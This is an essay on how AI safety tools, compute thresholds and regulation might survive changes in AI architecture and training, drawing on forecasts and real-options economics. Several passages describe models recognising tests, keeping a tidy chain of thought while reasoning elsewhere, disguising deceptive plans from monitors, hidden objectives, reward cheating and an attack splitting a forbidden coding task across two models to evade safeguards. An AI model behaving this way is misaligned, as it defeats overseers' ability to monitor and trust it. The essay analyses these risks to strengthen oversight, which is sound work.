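# Designing AI safety infrastructure to outlast changes in how AI is built

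## Safety infrastructure and what it depends on

AI safety infrastructure consists of the lasting tools, hardware, institutions and rules that people use to measure, understand and govern AI systems. It includes tests that developers run before releasing a model, software for inspecting a model's internals, controls on the chips used for training, and laws that place duties on the companies that build models. Most of this infrastructure developed around a single paradigm, or shared way of building AI, which covers how systems are structured, how they are trained and how they use computing power. Parts of that paradigm have changed within a year or two, which is often less time than a legislature needs to pass a statute. Anyone who funds safety infrastructure therefore has a practical reason to ask how much of it will still work after the next change, and what it would cost to make more of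 it last.

### How developers build a leading system

Nearly every leading AI system is a neural network. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe these networks as layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them on, until the last layer produces an answer. Every connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, rather than relying on people to write rules by hand. Activations are the numbers that flow through the units while the network handles a particular input. In an ordinary model, the weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

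The architecture is the plan for how the units connect. Most leading models use the transformer architecture. Its distinguishing part is attention, which identifies the earlier fragments of text most relevant to each fragment and draws information from them.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model practises predicting what comes next in an immense body of text and other data. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence this simple process produces. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track its progress using pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct fragment. A model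 that is certain of the right fragment scores 0, and one that gives it a one in eight chance scores about 2.08.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Models learn to solve science problems and write code at this stage, but pretraining loss does not depend on it, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

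Inference is the use of a finished model, and inference compute is the computing power the model uses to answer. A reasoning model uses more of it because it first writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube and made up a justification for every line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. It reasoned in plain English, so a person or another program could check its steps.

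### Three sizes of change

The smallest kind of change replaces a component inside the transformer. Full attention compares every fragment of a text with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only tenfold. Many developers now mix the two. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, use three linear attention layers for every full attention layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite-4.0-H among other released hybrids.

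At the far end of this range, whether to call a model a transformer with a new component is a matter of taste. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers the Zamba2 family of models, which use a different design, Mamba-2, as their backbone and include a block of transformer attention only about once every six layers.

A larger change introduces a new training or inference method and can leave the architecture unchanged. The main example is reasoning models, which spread from 2024. Developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning and let the models use more inference compute, which had a large effect on capability. The research group Epoch AI keeps a capability index that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April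 2024. Epoch AI links this only roughly to reasoning models, which is right because OpenAI did not release o1, the first well-known one, until that September.

The largest change would be a move to a different kind of system, such as one that is not a neural network or one that keeps rewriting its own weights while people use it. AI went through a change of this size when deep learning displaced programs made of hand-written rules. Auditors could read those rules, but they can't read billions of weights in the same way, so researchers had to invent new inspection methods almost from nothing. Today's safety infrastructure was built after that change and has not been through a similar one.

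The damage a change does to a safety tool depends on whether it affects the particular fact the tool relies on, so the size of the change isn't a reliable guide. Swapping one attention layer for another matters little to most users, but it can disable a tool that reads attention. Reasoning models kept the transformer but still disrupted measures that had nothing to do with architecture.

### What each kind of infrastructure reads

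Four kinds of safety infrastructure matter most. An evaluation suite consists of tasks, scoring rules and a harness, which is the software that connects an AI system to the tasks and records what it does. Interpretability tools help researchers work out what a network's internal activity represents. Compute governance uses rules and devices to track or restrict AI chips and the computing done on them. Regulation places legal duties on developers.

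| Infrastructure | What it reads or acts on | What it assumes about the paradigm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation suites | Behaviour on set tasks | The system behaves in a test as it will in use, and stays the same afterwards |
| Evaluation suites and monitors that also read the chain of thought | Written reasoning | The model does its important reasoning in words, and the words reflect it |
| Interpretability tools | Activations and weights | Information sits in known places in a known architecture |
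| Compute governance | Chips, and the number of operations they perform | Capable models need many specialised chips, and more training computation brings more capability |
| Regulation | The developing company | An identifiable company trains a distinct model and releases it at a definite time |

Evaluation suites seem the most durable of these, because black-box methods, which use only a system's behaviour, need no knowledge of its internals. A programming task with an automatic check can score a transformer, a hybrid or a person. But evaluations do assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in real use, and that the tasks are hard enough to measure its abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which undermines the first assumption. Tasks also become too easy as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues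 at the evaluation group METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Interpretability tools are white-box methods, which also read a system's internal numbers, so they depend on where in the architecture each computation happens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* gives an example. When a hybrid model retrieves a fact from earlier in a text, the full-attention layers fetch it, but the linear layers construct the query that determines what to fetch. A tool built for ordinary transformers and applied only to the full-attention layers would find the retrieval but miss how the query is constructed. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know little about how the most advanced models are made, so an outside researcher may be unable to tell whether a tool's assumption still holds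 for a closed model.

Compute governance centers on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one NVIDIA A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 such chips, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. A training run that large is hard to hide, its compute is easy to calculate in advance, and a cloud provider can verify the total without seeing any trade secrets. Heim and Koessler concluded that no other measure was better suited to identifying models for closer scrutiny.

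However, Heim and Koessler claimed only that compute tracks capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computation, with 14% the highest figure they knew of for a general-purpose model. Those figures reflected how developers worked in 2024. Heim and Koessler knew that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, and they expected this to happen gradually. They wanted thresholds to serve as a first filter, followed by capability tests, and to be revised over time.

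Regulators often use that filter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Most of these duties depend little on how the model works inside. For example, a company can report a serious incident whatever the model's architecture. The compute threshold can become outdated much more easily than the duties, and if it stops identifying risky models, duties that would still be useful can end up applying to no one.

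Safety infrastructure also depends on there being a company to hold responsible. Distillation, in which one model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one, lets others acquire capabilities cheaply. Bengio and colleagues cite work that fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. They also describe training methods that spread the work over several data centres, which reduces the need for a large central cluster. Much of what a product can do now comes from the software and tools around the model, which another firm may have written. Each of these developments makes it harder to decide who should bear a duty.

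### What a change can do to a tool

After a change in how AI is built, some tools still work as they are. The programming task with an automatic check does, provided it is still hard enough. Other tools work after repair. A harness that cuts off every answer at a fixed length would be unfair to a reasoning model, which might reach the limit while still thinking, but an engineer can raise the limit and keep the tasks and the scoring. A repair may take little work or nearly as much as building a new tool, and much of the case for preparing in advance depends on that difference.

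Some safety tools will have to be discarded when model designs change. For example, a monitor that searches a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent is useless if the model stops writing one. This could happen with recurrent depth, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly so that the model does more of its reasoning without words. Discarding a tool is expensive, but everyone involved knows that it is gone.

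The most dangerous outcome is a tool that keeps giving readings after their meaning has changed. This would happen to a monitor of written reasoning if the model kept producing a tidy chain of thought while doing the real work elsewhere. Pretraining loss is a measured example. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The loss was measured correctly, but someone who relied on it alone would have concluded that little had changed.

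A compute threshold can fail unnoticed in the same way. Suppose legislators set it at 10^26 operations because they expect the worrying models to exceed it, and developers then learn to get the same capability from fewer operations. The count would still be accurate, but the law would no longer cover a capable model trained below the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese technology site (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). A threshold at that level can miss capable models if regulators use nothing else.

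Failures of this sort are hard to catch because they produce no error message, whereas a harness that crashes gets fixed the same week. A model that recognises a test and behaves well in it produces the clean score everyone was hoping for. Detecting the failure usually requires a second instrument that relies on something different. For example, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is visible only with both the loss and the capability scores. This is a reason to keep several overlapping tools even when one seems good enough, though two tools that share an assumption can fail together.

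### What the evidence can show

It is hard to predict which of these outcomes a given tool will have, and the available evidence is of very different kinds. Expert arguments and forecasts can show what informed people expect and why. There is little other evidence about a change that hasn't happened yet, and how much weight a forecast deserves depends on the forecaster's record and reasons. Economic theory can also help, by combining options theory, which deals with the value of being able to decide later, with work on modular design, which deals with products made of replaceable parts. Together they can show when flexibility is worth its cost, but only if somebody supplies figures for the uncertainty and for the cost of a later change.

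Weapons programmes provide evidence from real projects. Some weapons stay in service for decades while their electronics go out of date several times, so the programmes' costs and delays can show whether replaceable parts delivered what their advocates promised. The comparison with AI is the weak point, because military programmes plan upgrades years ahead, while an AI method can spread in months.

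Measurements made while AI methods were changing are the most direct evidence, because they concern the tools in question. But they cover few transitions, and several things changed at once in each, so it is hard to identify causes. An experiment can isolate the cause by moving one tool from one architecture to another and keeping everything else the same, but researchers mostly run such experiments on models much smaller than the leading ones.

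An engineering proposal can show that a design is feasible on paper and what it would require. The device's durability is a conjecture until someone has built it and someone else has tried to defeat it. The text of a law establishes who may change a threshold or a definition, and by what procedure, but not whether they will do it in time.

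## Expert arguments and forecasts about a change of method

Safety researchers have argued for years about how much of their work would survive a change in how developers build AI. They disagree less than their tone suggests. Both sides can accept that tests of behaviour would still run on a new kind of system, and that some tools for reading a network's internals would break. They disagree about whether the surviving tests would still measure the same thing, and whether the change will come before or after AI systems take over most of the research. Forecasters have mostly addressed whether the transformer will remain the leading architecture, rather than how much safety work would survive a change.

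### The case that most work carries over

Optimists grant, for the sake of argument, the pessimists' premise that the first AI system able to take control away from people will not be a language model. A language model here means a system that developers pretrain on a large body of data and then refine with further training. The first system able to take control might instead gain most of its abilities by updating a memory bank while people use it, combine a neural network with explicit symbolic rules, or consist of many agents that are far more capable together than any one of them is alone. Optimists argue that safety work on language models could still help, through what they call direct and indirect transfer.

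Direct transfer means applying an existing tool to the new system, or repeating an existing experiment on it. Behavioural tests are easy to transfer because the tasks and the harness should work without modification. Automated auditors, which are AI agents that interact with another system to probe it for bad behaviour, should also work unmodified.

Experiments can carry over to a new kind of AI system, but researchers would have to rerun them because the original findings might not hold. In one kind of experiment, a team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In another, researchers give a model tasks whose scoring it can cheat, then watch whether learning to cheat makes it behave worse elsewhere. Researchers could repeat either procedure, perhaps with the same tasks, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work. If so, the full code and training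 environments that a lab publishes would stay useful for longer than its findings.

Even some interpretability work might survive a change of method. Many current methods use sparse decomposition, which breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of them active at once, and labels each by the contexts that activate it. Whatever its architecture, a general system needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, which gives some reason to expect sparse components in other designs too. The argument also depends on the hypothesis that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways, which researchers can test directly.

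Indirect transfer works through today's models themselves. Language models will probably help to write the code, choose the data and run the training for whatever replaces them. People could also use a language model they trust to monitor the successor. On this account, a well-aligned language model (one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) stays valuable even if every tool for inspecting it becomes useless. But besides refraining from sabotage, the model has to do its honest best on research that people find hard to check, and it must not announce success too early.

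The people who make this case also supply some of the better objections to it:

- Research on the chain of thought has little to offer if the new system has no visible reasoning.
- The new system may generalise differently from its training. A questionnaire that reliably picks out flattering language models might have no power to predict flattery in something else.
- When researchers deliberately train bad behaviour into a system in order to study it, the result may resemble natural misbehaviour less closely than it does in a language model.
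- A different system might be better at noticing tests.
- Language models that help with safety research can speed up the development of their successors too.

The argument also assumes that the new system is not wildly superhuman and that people can train it to do specific things.

These objections matter more than their place at the end of the argument suggests. A black-box test will run on a new system almost by definition, but researchers can learn whether its scores still predict anything only by comparing them with what the system does in real use. So even the most portable evaluation suite must be revalidated after each large change. The optimistic case doesn't include an estimate of how much work this would take, or a comparison between the value of work on language models and the value of whatever else the same researchers could be doing.

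### Tools that depend on a network's structure

The opposing argument begins with the idea of a substrate, the environment an algorithm needs in order to run. For a language model, the substrate includes the transformer architecture and the chips it runs on. Someone who understood a complicated program on one substrate might be little help in debugging it on another. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any computer program, but knowing how a program works there would not help anyone fix it on a laptop.

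On this view, interpretability research depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for its techniques to keep finding what they are designed to find. The second is that facts about that structure support reliable conclusions about behaviour. A series of scenarios, from modest to radical, challenges both assumptions.

In the mildest case, the model doesn't change. Suppose researchers have built good probes, small detectors that read a model's activations, to look for signs that it is pursuing a goal. A company then gives the model an external memory and software tools. The probes still work perfectly, but part of the planning now happens in notes and tool calls, so the activations no longer contain the whole plan.

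A new architecture can make existing interpretability tools less useful, as the transformer has already done. Earlier tools assumed that models processed information step by step, but attention let information skip past those steps. Mamba, the transformer alternative that forms the backbone of the Zamba2 models, caused less disruption. Its computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but researchers still had to alter their transformer tools to use that equivalence.

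AI systems might also design the new architecture, without regard for whether people can understand it. A precedent dates from 1996, when Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by mutation and selection, to lay out on a reprogrammable chip a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the winning design had no connection to the path between input and output. An engineer reading the wiring diagram would have thought them unnecessary, but the circuit did not work properly without them. They affected it through electromagnetic coupling with neighbouring parts of the chip.

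In the more radical scenarios, a system rewrites its own architecture, or restates a deceptive plan in abstract terms that its monitors do not recognise as deception. Harmful behaviour might also spread across several systems, each of which looks harmless. Attackers can already do a crude version of this by splitting up a forbidden programming job. They give the hard but harmless parts to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but malicious parts to a weak one, and get vulnerable code without breaking the strong model's safeguards.

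These scenarios deserve very different weight. The first two describe things that developers do now. The evidence for self-rewriting systems and for plans that disguise themselves is mostly conjecture, plus a few contrived experiments. The architectural cases on record support a milder conclusion than the argument's, because researchers lost time when Mamba arrived but did adapt their tools. The last scenario is a problem for behavioural testing as well as interpretability, a point its proponents could emphasise more. The strong model and the weak model would each pass a behavioural test on their own, because neither can do the whole job.

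In a 2018 version of the pessimistic case, the problem is called a "paradigmatic gap" and illustrated with horses. New York had more than a hundred thousand horses in the 1890s, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. A sensible planner would have invested in better ways of removing it, since the growing city needed transport. Then the car made the manure problem irrelevant and brought new problems, such as exhaust fumes. Some dangers persisted, since cars run people over as horses did, but nobody could have developed airbags and stop lights from what they knew about handling runaway horses.

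The analogy distinguishes two ways of wasting effort: solving a problem that will disappear, and solving a lasting problem in a way that works only with current technology. It was accompanied by a list of features of machine learning that might go out of date within decades, including learning by small adjustments to weights and the division between training a system and releasing it. Both are still standard eight years later, but the kind of system that safety researchers study changed faster. Much of the work that the 2018 argument criticised used agents learning by trial and error in tiny simulated worlds, on the reasoning that a method that failed there would fail anywhere, but the leading systems turned out to be language models.

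### Whether small improvements add up

Experts also disagree about the value of incremental work, which fills most research careers. Its defenders argue that many fields advance through small improvements that combine easily. In AI, better training data helps with almost any architecture, and teams can improve attention, optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) and low-level code separately. Even a larger change such as Mamba keeps many of the old components. Medicine and mechanical engineering seem to progress in a similar way. All these fields have had paradigm shifts that made earlier work obsolete, but such shifts are rare, and AI safety may not have one before AI systems can do all the research.

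The reply is that small improvements add up only after somebody has solved the central problem. Deep learning has done that for capabilities, so small improvements work there. If nobody knows how to align a system much more intelligent than people, progress on the sub-problems of current methods will probably not carry over to whatever method eventually does it. An engineer's experience with surgical robots partly supports this. In a new design, the hard part is often finding out which instruments the robot must hold and how far it must move. If the team gets those requirements wrong, the design fails even with excellent components. Yet robotics as a whole looks like a long series of small advances, with the bottleneck moving from gearboxes to motors to processors and, lately, to vision and batteries.

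Defenders of incremental work agree with their critics that new paradigms will probably arrive before AI becomes wildly superhuman, if only because AI systems will be doing so much research by then. They disagree about whether people can safely hand alignment research over to AI systems. The critics think this is unsafe while those systems may produce work that looks sound on a quick review but is flawed. They also argue that people would have to understand a good deal about the next shift themselves to recognise research that will survive it. The defenders answer that we can judge a researcher's competence and honesty from other work, without checking every result, and that the same could hold for an AI.

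Neither side has much data, and who is right depends on how well anyone can verify research. For someone choosing what to fund, the dispute matters far more for alignment methods than for infrastructure. A rule requiring companies to report incidents, or a harness for running tests, can be useful after a change of method without solving the central problem.

### What one developer assumes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Unlike most safety plans, it states its assumptions about the paradigm. Its first core assumption is that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of increasing AI capability for the foreseeable future.

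They support it by answering two objections. One is that progress will hit a wall. They argue that computing power, data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, that all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until about 2030, and that this growth will continue to produce more capable systems. In the figures they rely on, training compute for the largest models had grown about fourfold a year, and algorithmic progress was halving the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a factor of roughly 2.8 a year. Multiplying the two gives about an elevenfold annual increase in effective compute.

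Shah and colleagues give economic reasons to doubt that a rival paradigm will take over. Companies have bought chips and trained staff for the current approach, and those investments would lose value if they left it. As long as the approach keeps producing results, investors have little reason to fund slower and riskier alternatives, and no mature alternative shows similar promise. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the rising cost of training gives people a growing incentive to find something cheaper, and they call the case against a rival paradigm "not decisive".

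They also explain what happens if they are wrong. If progress stalls, the dangerous systems their plan prepares for do not arrive, so the plan's failure does little harm. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. Few developers have been this candid, and outsiders can now watch for a new paradigm as a sign that the plan needs rethinking.

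The assumption that the current paradigm will continue still allows for large changes in method, because Shah and colleagues define the paradigm broadly. Their definition has three parts: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capability, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. Their examples of a real departure are systems that make minimal use of learning and emulations of human brains. By that standard, reasoning models were not a departure, and replacing attention entirely would not be one either. The assumption could therefore hold even if half of a developer's interpretability tools stopped working.

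Other assumptions in the plan are narrower. It sets aside the risk that a model's goals might drift as it reasons, partly because current architectures give up much of their capacity for long step-by-step computation in exchange for fast parallel training. According to the plan, sufficiently powerful reasoning may need significant architectural innovation. Recurrent depth would be a move in that direction. The plan also assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear first in frontier models from centralised developers. If they came instead from a combination of easily copied components, safeguards on one component would not stop anyone who could rebuild it without them.

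Parts of the plan would survive a large shift. Access controls, logging and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) treat the model as an untrusted insider, and a security team can apply them to almost any software that takes actions. Interpretability methods for language models are much more vulnerable to such a shift. Shah and colleagues note that alignment work can also transfer indirectly, because an aligned model will try its best to align its successor, whereas safeguards that only contain a misaligned model provide no such help. So if the point of today's work is to prepare for a different kind of system, containment helps less than alignment does.

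DeepMind's preference for methods that fit the current pipeline is reasonable for a company that thinks powerful AI is plausible by 2030 and wants measures it could apply at short notice. Shah and colleagues also recommend that others invest in slower research, such as the science of deep learning and formal methods, the attempt to prove properties of software mathematically.

### What forecasters expect

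In the best-known forecast about architecture, Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face that transformers would still lead on 1 January 2027. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold that copies the wager, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing.

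Rush explained the bet to Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*. One reason was that S4, an early state space model related to Mamba, was doing well on various tasks. Another was that Rush had looked back over five years of transformers for a talk and found that nothing important in the core design had changed. But Rush already expected to lose, because training a very large model takes years of planning, which makes developers conservative. Chip makers then build hardware that suits the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to try. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. Rush's arguments were nearly the same as those DeepMind's researchers made three years later, even though Rush had a stake in the opposite result.

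In 2024, will_aldred and elifland asked on Metaculus, a forecasting site, whether transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on the same date. An older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), drew more forecasters and had an earlier deadline. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* extends further into the future.

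| Forecast | Date of the figure | What would have to be true | Forecasters | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| will_aldred and elifland, Metaculus | October 2024 | Transformers lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | 13 | 72% |
| Metaculus | Later | The same | 16 | 90% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | The same | 19 | 98% |
| Manifold | April 2026 | A transformer-like model leads on 1 January 2027 | Play-money traders | 64% |
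| Metaculus | Before December 2025 | Transformer-derived designs lead language modelling in December 2025 | 65 | 90% |
| Manifold | February 2026 | The first AGI is a transformer | Play-money traders | 44% |

Part of the rise from 72% to 98% reflects the shorter time left before the deadline. If the transformer had been equally likely to lose its lead in any month, a 72% chance of lasting from October 2024 to the deadline would have become about 85% by November 2025 without anyone changing their mind. The rest of the rise could come from new evidence or from half a dozen new forecasters, but with only 19 people it is hard to tell. The gap between 98% on one site and 64% on another five months later is a further reason not to take either figure very literally.

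With less than a month to go, Frankle looks likely to win. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey of the field that found no model without a transformer in the top ten on major benchmarks. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. Altman set no date, so he and Frankle could both be right.

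The report of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) includes a poll on the route to AGI. Van der Weij reports that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% were from companies, and that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, over 60% thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working with explicit rules and symbols. That change would be comparable in scale to the shift to deep learning.

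Heads of AI companies have said nearly the opposite. Fortune (2025) reported the poll alongside a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AGI could come as early as 2026, and noted that such predictions help to justify enormous spending on hardware. Academics have an interest too, since universities would have a larger role if the field needed new ideas. In January 2026, leading figures at Davos still disagreed over whether language models would be enough or AI needed a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026).

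Forecasters' records help somewhat in weighing these views. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score is weak evidence because it represents only 5 problems out of 15, but the institute had found the same tendency to underestimate progress on three older benchmarks.

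Some of these forecasts depend on what experts believe about architecture. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Panellists who gave low odds often argued that language models could not do it and that AI would need entirely new architectures. Most of those who gave high odds thought that improved language models would be enough, especially with specialised tools and human collaborators. Experts have underestimated current methods on several benchmarks, so some scepticism is warranted when people argue that those methods can't do a particular thing and that a new paradigm must therefore be near. Respondents to the poll of AI researchers may have relied partly on such arguments.

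How long safety infrastructure has to last also depends on when AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that in the spring of 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did come, expected it in 2050. The definition was demanding, and the same experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Infrastructure that has to last until 2050 would need to work for more than twice as long as the transformer, introduced in 2017, has existed, while an AGI that arrives in two years might come before any new architecture does. Someone who shares the company leaders' timelines therefore has less reason to design for new architectures, though training methods can still change within two years.

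### What the transformer's survival leaves open

It would be easy to take the 98% figure as reassurance that today's safety tools will keep working. Let *p* be the probability that transformers stay on top, *a* the probability that a given tool works if they do, and *b* the probability that it works if they don't. The chance that the tool works is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If *p* is 0.98 and *a* is 0.5, the answer is between 0.49 and 0.51 for any value of *b*. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on *a*, which none of these forecasts cover.

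For many tools, *a* is probably well below 1, because the label "transformer-like" covers a wide range of models. Rush has reportedly accepted that a mixture of experts, a model that sends each fragment of text through only some of its parts, counts if the experts are transformers. Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model, which produces its output by gradually removing noise, would count if it consisted mainly of transformer blocks. Someone asked on Manifold about hybrids such as Jamba, and the terms quoted there do not settle whether they count. The market on the first AGI has a more careful definition, which requires information to move between positions in the text mainly through attention layers, but it includes linear attention. A model could therefore replace every full-attention layer with a linear one and still qualify, even though a tool that reads full attention would not work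 on it.

The larger problem is that a paradigm can change while its architecture stays the same. Reasoning models kept the transformer but made pretraining loss a poor guide to capability. One trader on Manifold stopped betting against the transformer because they believed researchers would mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. That shift would make the transformer more likely to last, but it should worry anyone who relies on pretraining loss or on a faithful chain of thought. Recurrent depth raises the same problem. A developer could run ordinary transformer layers in a loop, which could win Frankle his bet and still leave much less written reasoning to monitor.

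A win for Rush would have been no more informative about the tools that don't depend on architecture. Automatically checked tasks and incident-reporting duties would have worked as before if a state space model had taken the lead in 2026. A funder would need a forecast about a specific tool, such as whether a particular deception probe, retrained but not redesigned, will still catch a stated share of planted lies in the best open-weight model of January 2028.

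## The theory of paying for flexibility in advance

Anyone who builds a safety tool has to decide how much to spend on making it adaptable before they know how AI development will change. Firms face a similar problem when they build factories, bridges and computers, and economists have a theory for it. The theory's central idea is the real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest or make a change after learning more. The name comes from finance, where a call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. The holder profits if the share rises far enough, and loses only the cost of the option if it falls.

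### How a real option gets its value

Real options come in several forms. An oil company can wait for a better price before it develops a field, and the owner of a small factory on a large plot can expand the factory. A power station that can run on gas or oil can switch between them. A firm can abandon a half-finished project and save the rest of its cost. Similarly, a safety team might put off building an expensive interpretability tool until a new architecture settles down, add tasks to an evaluation suite, switch to a backup monitor, or retire a tool whose readings no longer mean anything.

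Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), stress that firms can rarely undo an investment and that the conditions they invest in stay uncertain. A small example shows why the combination matters. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has a net value of $300. But the firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. That plan is worth

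½ × (1,500 − 800/1.1) ≈ $386,

where 1,500 is today's value of selling a widget for $150 every year from next year on. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $86. A firm that follows the usual business-school rule, which is to invest whenever a project's expected value exceeds its cost, would build today and lose that amount.

Uncertainty can make this freedom more valuable. Suppose next year's price will be either $200 or nothing, still averaging $100. Building now is still worth $300, but waiting is now worth $636, because the firm gains more if the price rises and can choose not to build if it falls. If the price could move only to $110 or $90, waiting would be worth $273, less than building at once. The firm would build at either price, so waiting would just cost it a year of sales. Uncertainty makes flexibility valuable only when some outcome would change the decision. A team that would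 build the same tests for any architecture gains nothing by waiting to see which one wins.

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that, in general, being able to expand later weakens the case for investing now, while being able to get money back strengthens it. In the widget example, if a buyer would take the factory for the full $800 if the price of widgets fell, building at once would be worth $414, more than waiting. A safety team that rents chips by the month, or writes code that other projects can reuse, has a similar reason to start early.

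Most projects face new uncertainty every year. Pindyck also presents a model by McDonald and Siegel in which a project's value fluctuates continuously. The firm should invest only when that value reaches a threshold *V*\*, which is a multiple of the cost *I*:

*V*\* = *I* × *β*/(*β* − 1)

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}

*r* is the interest rate, *σ* is the annual volatility of the project's value, and *δ* is the yearly cost of delay as a share of that value. If *r* and *δ* are both 4% and volatility is 20%, then *β* is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should commit. At 30% volatility, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. If volatility stays at 20% but the cost of delay doubles to 8%, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times.

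The behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s fits this model. Oil prices fell, but uncertainty about future prices rose. Pindyck reports that the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill later, while cutting spending on development.

### Flexibility in engineering design

Engineers usually have to build something now, so they ask which later changes the first version should allow for. For example, the original designers of the bridge over the Tagus in Portugal made it strong enough to carry a second deck for trains, at considerable extra cost, and engineers connected it to the urban rail system many years later.

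De Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006), in *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, show how to price such a feature, using a multi-storey garage modelled on one at the Bluewater shopping centre in England. The forecast is for 750 cars on opening day and another 750 after ten years. A planner who trusts it would build six floors and expect a net value of $6.24 million. However, demand could be 50% higher or lower than forecast. When de Neufville and colleagues simulated 2,000 possible futures, the expected value of the same garage fell to $2.87 million. Empty spaces lose money when demand is low, and a full garage earns nothing from the extra cars when demand is high, so the good futures don't make up for the bad ones.

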